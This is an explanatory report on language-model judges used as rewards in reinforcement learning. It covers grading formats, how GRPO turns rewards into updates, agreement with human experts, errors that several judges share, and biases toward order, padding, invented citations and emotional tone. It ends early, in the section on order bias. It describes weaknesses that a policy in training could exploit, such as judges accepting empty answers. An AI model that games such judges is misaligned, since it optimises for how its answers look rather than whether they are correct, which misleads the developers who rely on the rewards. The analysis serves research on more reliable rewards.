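# Language-model judges used as reward: agreement with experts, systematic biases and exploitation in training

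## How a judge's verdict becomes a reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text. Developers then refine them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts with high rewards more likely. The grader can be a person, an ordinary computer program or a second language model. When it is a language model, it is called the judge, and the model in training is called the policy. Research papers also call the judge a "verifier" or "generative reward model". The policy learns from the judge's verdicts, so how useful the training is depends on how accurately those verdicts reflect the quality of the answers.

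### Why developers use judges

Some tasks need no judge because a program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or run code against a set of tests, and give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has been very effective in mathematics and programming, but many useful tasks have no such check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good answer to an open question in medicine or science has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), which presents a model for finance, law, consulting and operations, gives diligence memos and litigation chronologies as examples of work that parsers and unit tests cannot check.

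Even with an answer key, a rule-based program may reject "3 hours" because the key lists "180 minutes", an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). A language model can often recognise that the two are equal.

People can grade almost anything, but they are slow, and reinforcement learning requires grading many outputs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) deals with domains where experts can give good feedback on only a small number of outputs. *Autorubric* (2026), a paper on a framework for automatic grading, includes a small demonstration that ran for 50 training steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, which makes 12,800 answers to grade. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer. A person who spent five minutes on each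 answer would need more than 1,000 hours.

### One training step

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a typical version of the loop in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The policy, a fairly small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, which was a question from medicine or science. The answers to one prompt differed because a language model picks each next word partly at random. A program sent each answer to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, along with the question and the grading instructions. The program then converted the judge's verdicts into numbers between 0 and 1, and the training algorithm used those 16 numbers to update the policy. The next step started with new prompts and the slightly changed policy.

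The judge's input is ordinary text. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) print the template they used for judging single answers. It contains the user's instruction, the policy's answer between a start marker and an end marker, and a short list of rules. The judge must first consider whether the answer carries out the instruction precisely, then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. It must reply with one integer from 0 to 9 and no explanation.

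Since the judge's reply is also text, a program has to turn it into a number, and someone has to decide how to handle replies that make no sense. OpenAI sells a training service with such graders. According to its documentation, the service sets scores outside the permitted range to the nearest limit and counts any reply that is not a number as 0.

Grading at this rate takes a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues trained their policies on four machines with eight graphics processors each, and used four more such machines just to run judges that reason before they score. The judge usually stays the same throughout training. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a paper on confidence and disagreement among judges, observes that researchers treat the choice of judge as a fixed implementation detail and mostly use a single model.

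### Four formats for the verdict

Judges grade in four main formats. The examples below all use the same exercise, which asks how long a train takes to travel 270 kilometres at 90 kilometres per hour, and why.

| Format | Example of the judge's task and verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one answer | "Rate this answer from 0 to 9." Verdict: 7 | The expected score |
| Choice between two answers | "Which answer is better, A or B?" Verdict: A | The answer's win rate within its group |
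| Comparison with a reference answer | "The correct answer is 180 minutes. Does '3 hours' match?" Verdict: yes | 1 for a match, 0 otherwise |
| Rubric | "States the travel time (weight 1.0). Divides distance by speed (weight 0.7)." Verdict: met; not met | Weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight: 1.0 / 1.7 = 0.59 |

A single score is coarse, since a judge may well give a 7 to most of the answers in a group. Liu and colleagues got finer distinctions from the same judge by using the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before it writes one. If the judge assigns 60% to 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 5, the reward is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.1.

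When the judge chooses between two answers at a time, an answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. In a group of eight, an answer that wins five of its seven comparisons earns 5/7, or about 0.71. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and Liu and colleagues found that training took roughly six times as long as with single scores. If the judge rules once on each pair, the average win rate in a group is always one half, regardless of the answers' quality, so the rewards can't be used to tell whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

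Some judges receive a reference answer, which is a known correct answer to compare against, and usually return a yes or no verdict. Huang and colleagues ran a rule-based checker first and used a judge of this kind only on the answers the checker rejected, which lengthened training by about a quarter. A judge with a reference can also give a graded score. In one of their comparison runs, Gunjal and colleagues had the judge rate each answer against the reference from 1 to 10, then rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1.

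A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often specific to one prompt, that the judge marks as met or not met. Gunjal and colleagues gave a weight of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls, which they phrased positively (for instance, "avoids misinformation"). If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one earns (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or about 0.76. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. Mahmoud and colleagues' reward also covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults. An answer earns the absolute value of the weight when the judge finds the fault absent.

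The formats in the table overlap. For example, a comparison with a reference answer is a rubric with a single criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and having it assign one overall score, which gave their best results.

### From reward to update

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself. It may be the worst in the group on an easy prompt and the best on a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that most of the experiments above use, therefore compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. For every answer it computes an advantage:

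advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the basic version, every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so an empty opening phrase gets as much credit as the decisive step of the argument.

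Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the judge accepts one. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about +2.65. Each of the seven others gets −0.125 / 0.33, or about −0.38. (Software that uses the sample formula for the standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, arrives at +2.47 and −0.35. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

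If the judge had accepted four of the eight answers, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a common one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantages grow when nearly all answers in a group pass, or nearly all fail, because they are divided by the standard deviation, which is then small.

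If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, makes this point. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide tells customers that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve through this training, where the grader determines what counts as success.

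The complete method also restrains changes to the policy in two ways. It limits how much a single update can gain by shifting the probability of any word, and it penalizes the policy for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. Many developers treat the penalty as optional, and Liu and colleagues left it out of their main runs because it brought no improvement.

### False positives and false negatives

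The advantage formula does not account for whether an accepted answer is correct. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts (false positives), and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects (false negatives).

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. The different denominators matter when most answers are wrong. If 20 of 100 answers are correct and both rates are 10%, the judge accepts 18 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the rewarded answers are wrong.

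In the group of eight, the effect of a mistake also depends on whether the judge accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. If the only accepted answer is wrong, it receives the full +2.65. If the judge accepts one correct answer and rejects another, the rejected one receives −0.38, the same small penalty as the wrong answers.

These definitions assume that someone knows which answers are correct, but what counts as correct is partly a matter of choice. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct final answer that rests on faulty steps. Accepting it is a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning, but not an error if only the result counts. Rubric judges can err on each criterion separately, and open questions have no answer key for identifying these errors. Mahmoud and colleagues instead compare the judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three stronger models. Such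 a panel is a reference judge, used only to check the training judge, whose verdicts are the reward. The reference judge can also be wrong. Scores from 0 to 9 don't divide clearly into acceptance and rejection, so an error is a score that is too high or too low.

### From AI feedback to rubric rewards

Language models' verdicts affected rewards indirectly before developers used them as rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced some of these people with a language model that used written principles to choose the less harmful of two answers. A reward model trained on those choices then supplied the reward for training the policy.

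Liu and colleagues cite several steps toward using a judge's verdict directly as a reward. In 2024 researchers used reasoning models as judges in safety training, and in 2025 others found that a judge worked better than a rule-based checker for general reasoning questions. Meanwhile DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had popularized training with GRPO and automatic checks, and a judge could replace those checks.

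In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using rewards from a judge that graded responses against rubrics. Compared with training on a judge's direct 1-to-10 scores, their best variant improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded HealthBench, so this gain partly reflects one model's standards. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that hardly needs a judge.

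Mahmoud and colleagues, among others, then adopted rubric rewards in their 2026 work. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* also trains the judge, using reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers, before using its verdicts to train the policy. Meta presents this as a single method for tasks whose answers are easy to verify, hard to verify or not verifiable.

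Customers can now buy this arrangement as a service. OpenAI's documentation on model graders describes prompting a separate model to grade the outputs of the model the customer is fine-tuning. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* guide states that graders provide the reward function during training.

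## How often judges agree with human experts

A developer can check a judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers and counting how often their verdicts match the judge's. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language-processing papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. Researchers who do check often find high agreement. How informative that agreement is depends on which answers were in the sample and how well the human graders agree with one another.

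### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Suppose people accept 900 of 1,000 answers as correct. The judge wrongly rejects 25 of those and wrongly accepts 25 of the other 100.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| Humans reject | 25 | 75 | 100 |
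| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The verdicts match on 875 + 75 = 950 of 1,000 answers, so the agreement rate is 95%. But the judge accepts 25 of the 100 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 25%. Because only 10% of the answers are wrong, mistakes on them hardly lower the agreement rate, and a program that accepted every answer would reach 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

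kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but ignored the content of the answers. Here both accept 90%, so they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the program that accepts everything gets. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. On that scale, the judge in the example agrees substantially with people.

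Kappa depends only weakly on whether the judge's mistakes are good answers marked bad or bad answers marked good. The next table varies the split between these two kinds of mistake while keeping the same 900 good answers, 100 bad answers and 50 total mistakes.

| The judge's 50 mistakes | Agreement rate | Kappa | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false acceptances | 95% | 0.64 | 50% | 0% |
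| 25 of each | 95% | 0.72 | 25% | 2.8% |
| 50 false rejections | 95% | 0.77 | 0% | 5.6% |

In training, the first judge would be much worse than the last because it would reward half of all wrong answers. Someone who sees only "95% agreement" can't tell the two judges apart.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a paper on risk prediction, a judge had to decide whether models' responses gave a faithful description. It agreed with the authors' labels on 102 of 105 responses (97%) by marking every response as faithful, including the three that the authors considered inaccurate. Its kappa was therefore 0 and its false-positive rate was 100%, though three inaccurate responses are too few to measure that rate well.

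A sample is more informative when its yes and no answers are more evenly balanced. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write programs that search code for flaws, compared Claude Opus 5 as a judge with the majority of three human graders on 600 yes-or-no items. They agreed on 92.7% of items, less than in the worked example. But the humans had answered yes to 332 items and no to 268, so chance agreement was only 50.6%, and kappa was 0.85. The judge answered yes to 8.6% of the items where the humans answered no (23 of 268, calculated from the published counts). Across the six groups of 100 items in the sample, that share ranged from 3% to 19%.

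Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and works for any number of graders:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha also suits scores on a scale. The usual version for ordered scores takes account of the distance between them, so two examiners who give an essay 1 and 8 count as disagreeing more than two who give it 7 and 8. In the worked example, the observed disagreement is 5% and the expected disagreement is 18%, so alpha is 0.72, the same as kappa. A negative value means graders disagree more than they would by chance. Kappa has variants for the same purposes. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and Fleiss' kappa handles three or more graders.

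Some papers report correlation instead, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Han and colleagues warn that a judge can have a near-perfect correlation with people while being consistently too harsh. In their example, a judge scores everything 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. A developer who wants to publish scores could not use that judge without correcting for its harshness. The same harshness would not affect GRPO, the training method described above, because the advantage formula subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any constant error. Errors matter in GRPO when they raise one answer above another in the same group.

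### Results from 2023 to 2026

Much of the early confidence in judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 questions with follow-ups, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on which of two chatbots had answered better. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 matched the human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. If each of the two answers wins half the time, 80% corresponds to a kappa of 0.6. The votes recorded which answer people preferred, so matching them is weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer.

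Han and colleagues tested correctness more directly by having three annotators with relevant expertise and 54 language models score 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against reference answers. The questions covered reading comprehension, technical support and company documents. Pairs of humans agreed at an average kappa of 0.80. The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, reached 0.81 with the humans, and 27 of the 54 models passed the study's test for judging at a human level or above. Larger models did not always agree better with the humans. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.81, while the newer Llama 3.1 with 405 billion scored 0.79.

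Results in medicine vary more. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies, most of them from 2025 and early 2026. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates with experts they compare, the rates range from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Kappa ranges from 0.59 to 0.88 over 10 studies, with a median of 0.78. The lowest agreement rate is for GPT-5.2 classifying medical terms as exact matches for, broader than, narrower than or unrelated to a database entry. The highest is for four judges that together graded questions based on clinical guidelines. Judges checking the facts in hospital summaries reached 0.89 over 13,290 statements, and those rating mental-health counselling reached 0.73. One study had an agreement rate of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59 on the same data, because one rating was much more common than the others.

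Several papers from the second half of 2026 tested more recent judges. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and three graduate annotators grade the same answers about little-known facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, used a code-running judge to check whether proposed formulas respect scientific constraints, and compared its verdicts with the majority verdict of five experts. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey*, used a judge to score machine-written surveys of the scientific literature. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared a judge's 1-to-5 scores with those of legal experts. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, had a judge mark models' analyses of fictional military crises against rubrics that planning experts had written.

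| Source | Task for the judge | Judge | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CheckerBench* | Assess programs that search for flaws in code | Claude Opus 5 | 0.85 |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | Grade answers about little-known facts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Huang, Liu and colleagues | Check formulas against scientific constraints | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.82 |
| Yang and colleagues | Score literature surveys | MiMo-V2.5 | 0.65 |
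| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Score legal answers from 1 to 5 | GPT-5.4 | 0.64 (weighted) |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Mark military analyses against a rubric | GPT-5.6 | 0.54 |

The comparison is rough, because some of these papers compare the judge with individual graders and others with a majority, and the mix of good and bad answers differs. Still, as in the medical review, kappa is high where the judge checks something narrow and lower where it has to weigh the quality of a long text. Even recent models don't always agree closely with experts. On the military task, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also gave the same prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 0.43, and Claude Opus 5, which reached 0.34. Part of GPT-5.6's lead may come from tuning, since the team kept whichever of two versions of the scoring rule agreed better with the experts on the same sample.

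Agreement is usually higher when researchers compare whole models instead of single answers. The judge in the Colombian study was stricter than the human experts by about half a point out of five, yet it ranked the models almost as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. On the military task, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced nearly the same ranking of 16 models (0.94) while disagreeing on 16% of individual verdicts. A model's average covers many verdicts, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. In training, each verdict counts toward the reward for one answer, and averaging across answers does not correct that reward. A judge that ranks models well may therefore be much less reliable as a reward.

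### Weak criteria behind a good average

Rubric judges give a separate verdict on each criterion, and their agreement with people can be excellent on one criterion and poor on another. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. They turned published case descriptions into 16 messages, collected responses from four models and wrote seven yes-or-no criteria with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Two people each graded all 64 responses on all seven criteria, for 448 verdicts per person. They agreed at a kappa of 0.80, then settled their differences to produce a consensus.

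Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.75 against that consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74. The vote's agreement with people was 0.97 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion. The first criterion is easy to check because the judge only has to look for a particular piece of advice. The second requires the judge to understand what the user believes and notice when the response adds to it. It also covers some of the most dangerous responses in the study, including one in which a model advised a user who believed in hostile green shadows to build a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical".

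The sample is small, and because the two graders had no clinical training, these figures measure agreement with careful laypeople applying clinicians' criteria. But the gap between 0.97 and 0.34 is large, and the overall figure of 0.74 does not show it. If a reward summed the scores on each criterion, a policy would get accurate feedback on referrals and very noisy feedback on delusions.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found a similar weakness. Their rubrics include serious mistakes that an analysis should avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. On the 22 verdicts about the most serious mistakes, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.21, compared with 0.54 overall. The majority of experts found the mistake absent in 91% of these cases, but the judge did so in only 55%, so it penalized many analyses that the experts considered free of the mistake. The graders' notes suggest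 that the disagreement arose because a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present, which confused people as well as the judge.

Agreement can also depend on who wrote the text. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of situation reports for humanitarian emergencies, the authors labelled 50 items from professionally written reports and 50 from machine-written ones without knowing the judges' decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa with these labels was 0.76 on the professional reports and 0.47 on the machine-written ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's kappa fell less, from 0.86 to 0.73. In training, everything the judge reads is machine-written, so a check against human texts could easily overstate its reliability. A check on ordinary answers can also overstate reliability, because some judges with a high kappa accept empty answers.

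### How human disagreement limits the figure

All of these figures treat the human verdict as the standard, but human graders make mistakes too, and a judge that gets those cases right is counted as wrong. Suppose every question has two possible verdicts, one of them right, and each human chooses the wrong one 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two humans then agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A perfect judge would agree with any one of them only 90% of the time, and nobody could tell from the agreement rate alone that the other 10% were the human's errors rather than the judge's.

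The usual remedy is to have several people grade each answer and take the majority. With three such graders, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases, so a perfect judge would score 97.2%. But a judge exactly as fallible as one human would agree with the majority in about 88% of cases, while the humans agree with each other in 82%. Comparing these two figures would make the judge seem better than the humans, even though it is equally accurate. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that judges agreed with the human majority more than pairs of humans agreed with each other, and cautions that the two figures are not symmetric for this reason.

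In the military study, how well the judge did relative to experts depended on the comparison used. Four planners with professional military training each graded the same 190 items. They split two against two on 26 of them, which left 164 with a majority. On those 164, the judge's kappa with the majority was 0.54, higher than the experts' average of 0.43 with one another. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead compared the judge with each expert separately, as they had done for the experts, its average was 0.40. They also removed one expert at a time and compared both the judge and that expert with the majority of the other three. On this test the judge scored 0.46 and the experts 0.52. So the judge was roughly as good as another planner, perhaps slightly worse. Its 78% agreement rate with the majority is hard to interpret without the experts' own figures.

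Fair comparisons of this sort can still favour the judge. Han and colleagues compared each judge with each human individually, and four judges scored distinctly above the human average. This would be expected if a judge makes fewer random errors than a person does. Another possible explanation, from Han and colleagues, is that such a judge oversimplifies and misses distinctions that people make in different ways. The agreement figures can't show which explanation is correct.

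Researchers also have to choose how to score a judge when experts disagree. Li and colleagues describe a study in which the same verdicts from a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Under the first measure, the judge counts as right whenever any expert agrees with it, so the test gets easier as experts disagree more.

Graders sometimes disagree because the grading rules leave the right verdict open, so disagreement is not always noise. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners and the LLM judges all received the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the essay. The examiners' alpha was only 0.36 across all 15 essays, but it was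 a respectable 0.75 across the ten essays on two of the three questions. Nearly all of the disagreement came from three essays on the remaining question.

Those three essays reached the correct conclusion but left out the section of the law that justifies it. The rules give at most 1 point to a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 to one with good reasoning, but don't specify how to score an answer with this omission. One examiner gave the essays 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. More careful grading would not have removed this disagreement, and averaging the scores would have produced a number that none of the examiners endorsed. A developer who wants to use such grades as a reward needs to know about the gap in the rules. An agreement statistic can show that something is wrong, but finding the gap required looking at the individual essays.

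### Why agreement among judges is not accuracy

On the same 15 essays, three leading judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) had an alpha of 0.77, more than twice that of the examiners. Because there were so few essays, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.54 to 0.91 for the judges and −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the test to 26 judges. On the three disputed essays, 22 of them gave average scores close to those of the two lenient examiners, and three landed in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano scored close to the strict examiner, though not consistently within that examiner's range.

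All three leading judges mentioned the missing section in their explanations for all three essays, but still placed the reasoning in a middle or upper category. Their agreement therefore reflects a shared reading of an ambiguous rule. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the majority of examiners will select for that reading, since a judge that graded like the strict examiner would score lower. A policy trained against almost any of these judges would learn that leaving out the decisive section lowers the reward only slightly, and a vote among the judges would not restore the strict examiner's objection.

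Human labels can be used to estimate how many errors two judges share. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol classify 300 words by how they were formed, for example as blends or abbreviations. Claude matched the human labels on 80.3% of the words and GPT on 79.7%, but they matched each other on 89%. They therefore gave the same label to at least 266 words, but both can have been right on at most 239, the number GPT got right, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 27. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 12 words, and not always with the same label. Most confusions were between blends and abbreviations, so the two companies' models seem to share a way of distinguishing them that differs from how people do it.

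Other studies show the same pattern but don't report enough detail for this calculation. In the military study, the three judges agreed with one another at kappas of 0.61 to 0.70, but none exceeded 0.54 with the experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) examined judges that compare replies to hateful posts. The open model OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.39 with other models and 0.11 with experts. On coherence, its kappa was 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B but 0.21 with the experts, so checking it only against Llama would have suggested that it was working well.

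Such agreement can arise in at least two ways. Li and colleagues point to shared training data and knowledge gaps, especially within one company's family of models, so that a judge misses errors made by related models. The prompt can also push different judges toward the same verdict. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges assessed how AI agents use software tools, with and without access to the correct result. They agreed with one another in 79.1% of cases with access and 92.6% without it. The paper attributes the higher figure to the prompt, which narrowed the range of verdicts, rather than to genuine consensus. If agreement were a sign of accuracy, one would expect the judges to agree more when they could see the correct result.

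The common advice to use several judges helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges each err on 10% of answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs on 2.8%. If they all err on the same answers, the vote still errs on 10% and costs three times as much. Real judges fall between these extremes. In the psychosis study, the vote of three (0.74) beat the average single judge (0.66) but not the best one (0.75). In *AgentJudgeBench*, a jury of six only matched the best single judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had better results with ratings of sentiment and toxicity, where averaging three different models reduced the deviation from human scores by more than a third. Voting is still useful when a developer doesn't know in advance which judge is best.

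In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that use tools, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unanimous on 91% of 607 cases. The paper carefully notes that this neither shows the judges are independent nor rules out correlated errors. Other studies use agreement among judges to decide which verdicts are correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten judges with various prompts, 60 combinations in all, on 600 answers to very hard questions. When at least 90% of the combinations gave the same verdict on an answer, the researchers treated that verdict as correct. This settled 553 cases, and they resolved the other 47 by hand. The average accuracy of 96.5% is therefore partly a measure of how well the judges agree with each other. An error shared by nearly all of them would count as a correct verdict, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge in general terms that this weakens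 their findings on accuracy. The same caution applies when researchers check a judge only against a stronger reference judge.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge without a reference answer has to work out the correct answer itself. If it can't, it has little basis for judging besides how convincing the answer sounds. Zheng and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they had GPT-4 compare two chatbots' answers to ten mathematics questions. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, and GPT-4 judged an incorrect answer correct in 14 of the 20 comparisons. Failures fell to 6 when they prompted it to reason step by step, and to 3 when they gave it a reference answer.

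Some of these failures were on problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked directly. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the chatbots' answers had misled it. A judge that can solve a problem can therefore still misgrade answers to it, because it reads a finished argument and may repeat the argument's mistake.

Later tests have focused on this weakness. JudgeBench, which Han and colleagues summarise, pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Many strong judges from 2024 scored only slightly better than chance on it. Today's models can solve far harder problems and so should be able to grade them, but developers also choose harder training questions as their policies improve, which presumably makes grading harder too.

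Judges also have trouble with tasks that need specialist knowledge. Li and colleagues report a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts in their normal form. When the researchers altered the concepts, kappa fell to 0.24. In another study, judges that assessed diagnostic codes confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and misread patients' medical histories, which made the models under test look better than they were. Li and colleagues conclude that fluency in medical language is not the same as competence in medicine. A sample made up mostly of familiar cases would not reveal the difference.

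A reference answer changes the task from solving a problem to comparing two texts, which much weaker models can do. In Han and colleagues' test, where every judge saw the reference, the small model Qwen3-4B had the same correlation with human scores as GPT-4o (0.82). Eight of the judges in the Thai study had also taken the exam as candidates, and their own results did not predict how well they graded. Grok 4.1 Fast earned the lowest mark of the eight, 8 points out of 30, yet as a judge it agreed most closely with the two lenient examiners. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, but a judge that had the reference answer evidently didn't need to be able to write one itself.

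Giving judges the correct answer helps only where reference answers exist, and the judges can still err in opposite directions. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, all judges saw the correct answer and were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate by the consensus standard. On the 124 answers where the 60 combinations were nearly but not fully unanimous, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false acceptances and all of GPT-5.5's were false rejections. The wording of the prompt also changed the mix of errors, though it barely changed accuracy. False acceptances made up 81% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long prompt that included detailed instructions and examples.

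## Biases toward order, length and surface style

A judge is biased when it consistently favours or penalizes a feature unrelated to quality, such as which answer came first or which one has bullet points. To measure a bias, researchers change only that feature, keep the answer's content the same and see whether the verdict changes.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this method. They had a language model pad an answer, rewrite it in an emotional tone or attach an invented source, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Because a judge may give a different verdict even when it receives exactly the same prompt again, they also sent every original prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran these tests on newer judges and used the difference as their measure of bias:

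excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on plain repetition

In Ye and colleagues' data, swapping the order of two answers changed 43% of ChatGPT's verdicts and 18% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Repeating the comparison without swapping changed 9% and 14%, respectively. Subtracting these rates leaves an excess of 34 percentage points for ChatGPT but only 4 for GPT-4 Turbo. The next table gives the excess for all six of their judges, calculated from the published rates.

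| Edit | Lowest excess | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 4 | 12 | 34 |
| Padding an answer | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Adding an invented citation | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Rewriting in an emotional tone | 19 | 32 | 34 |

These judges are from 2024, and several of the figures have since changed a great deal. In every row except the first, a model rewrote the answers and may have altered more than the intended feature. The first row only swaps the order of the two answers, which leaves their text unchanged.

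### Order

In the swap test, a judge sees the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. The consistency rate is the share of pairs that get the same verdict both times. A judge that always picks the first answer has a consistency rate of zero, because the winner changes with every swap.

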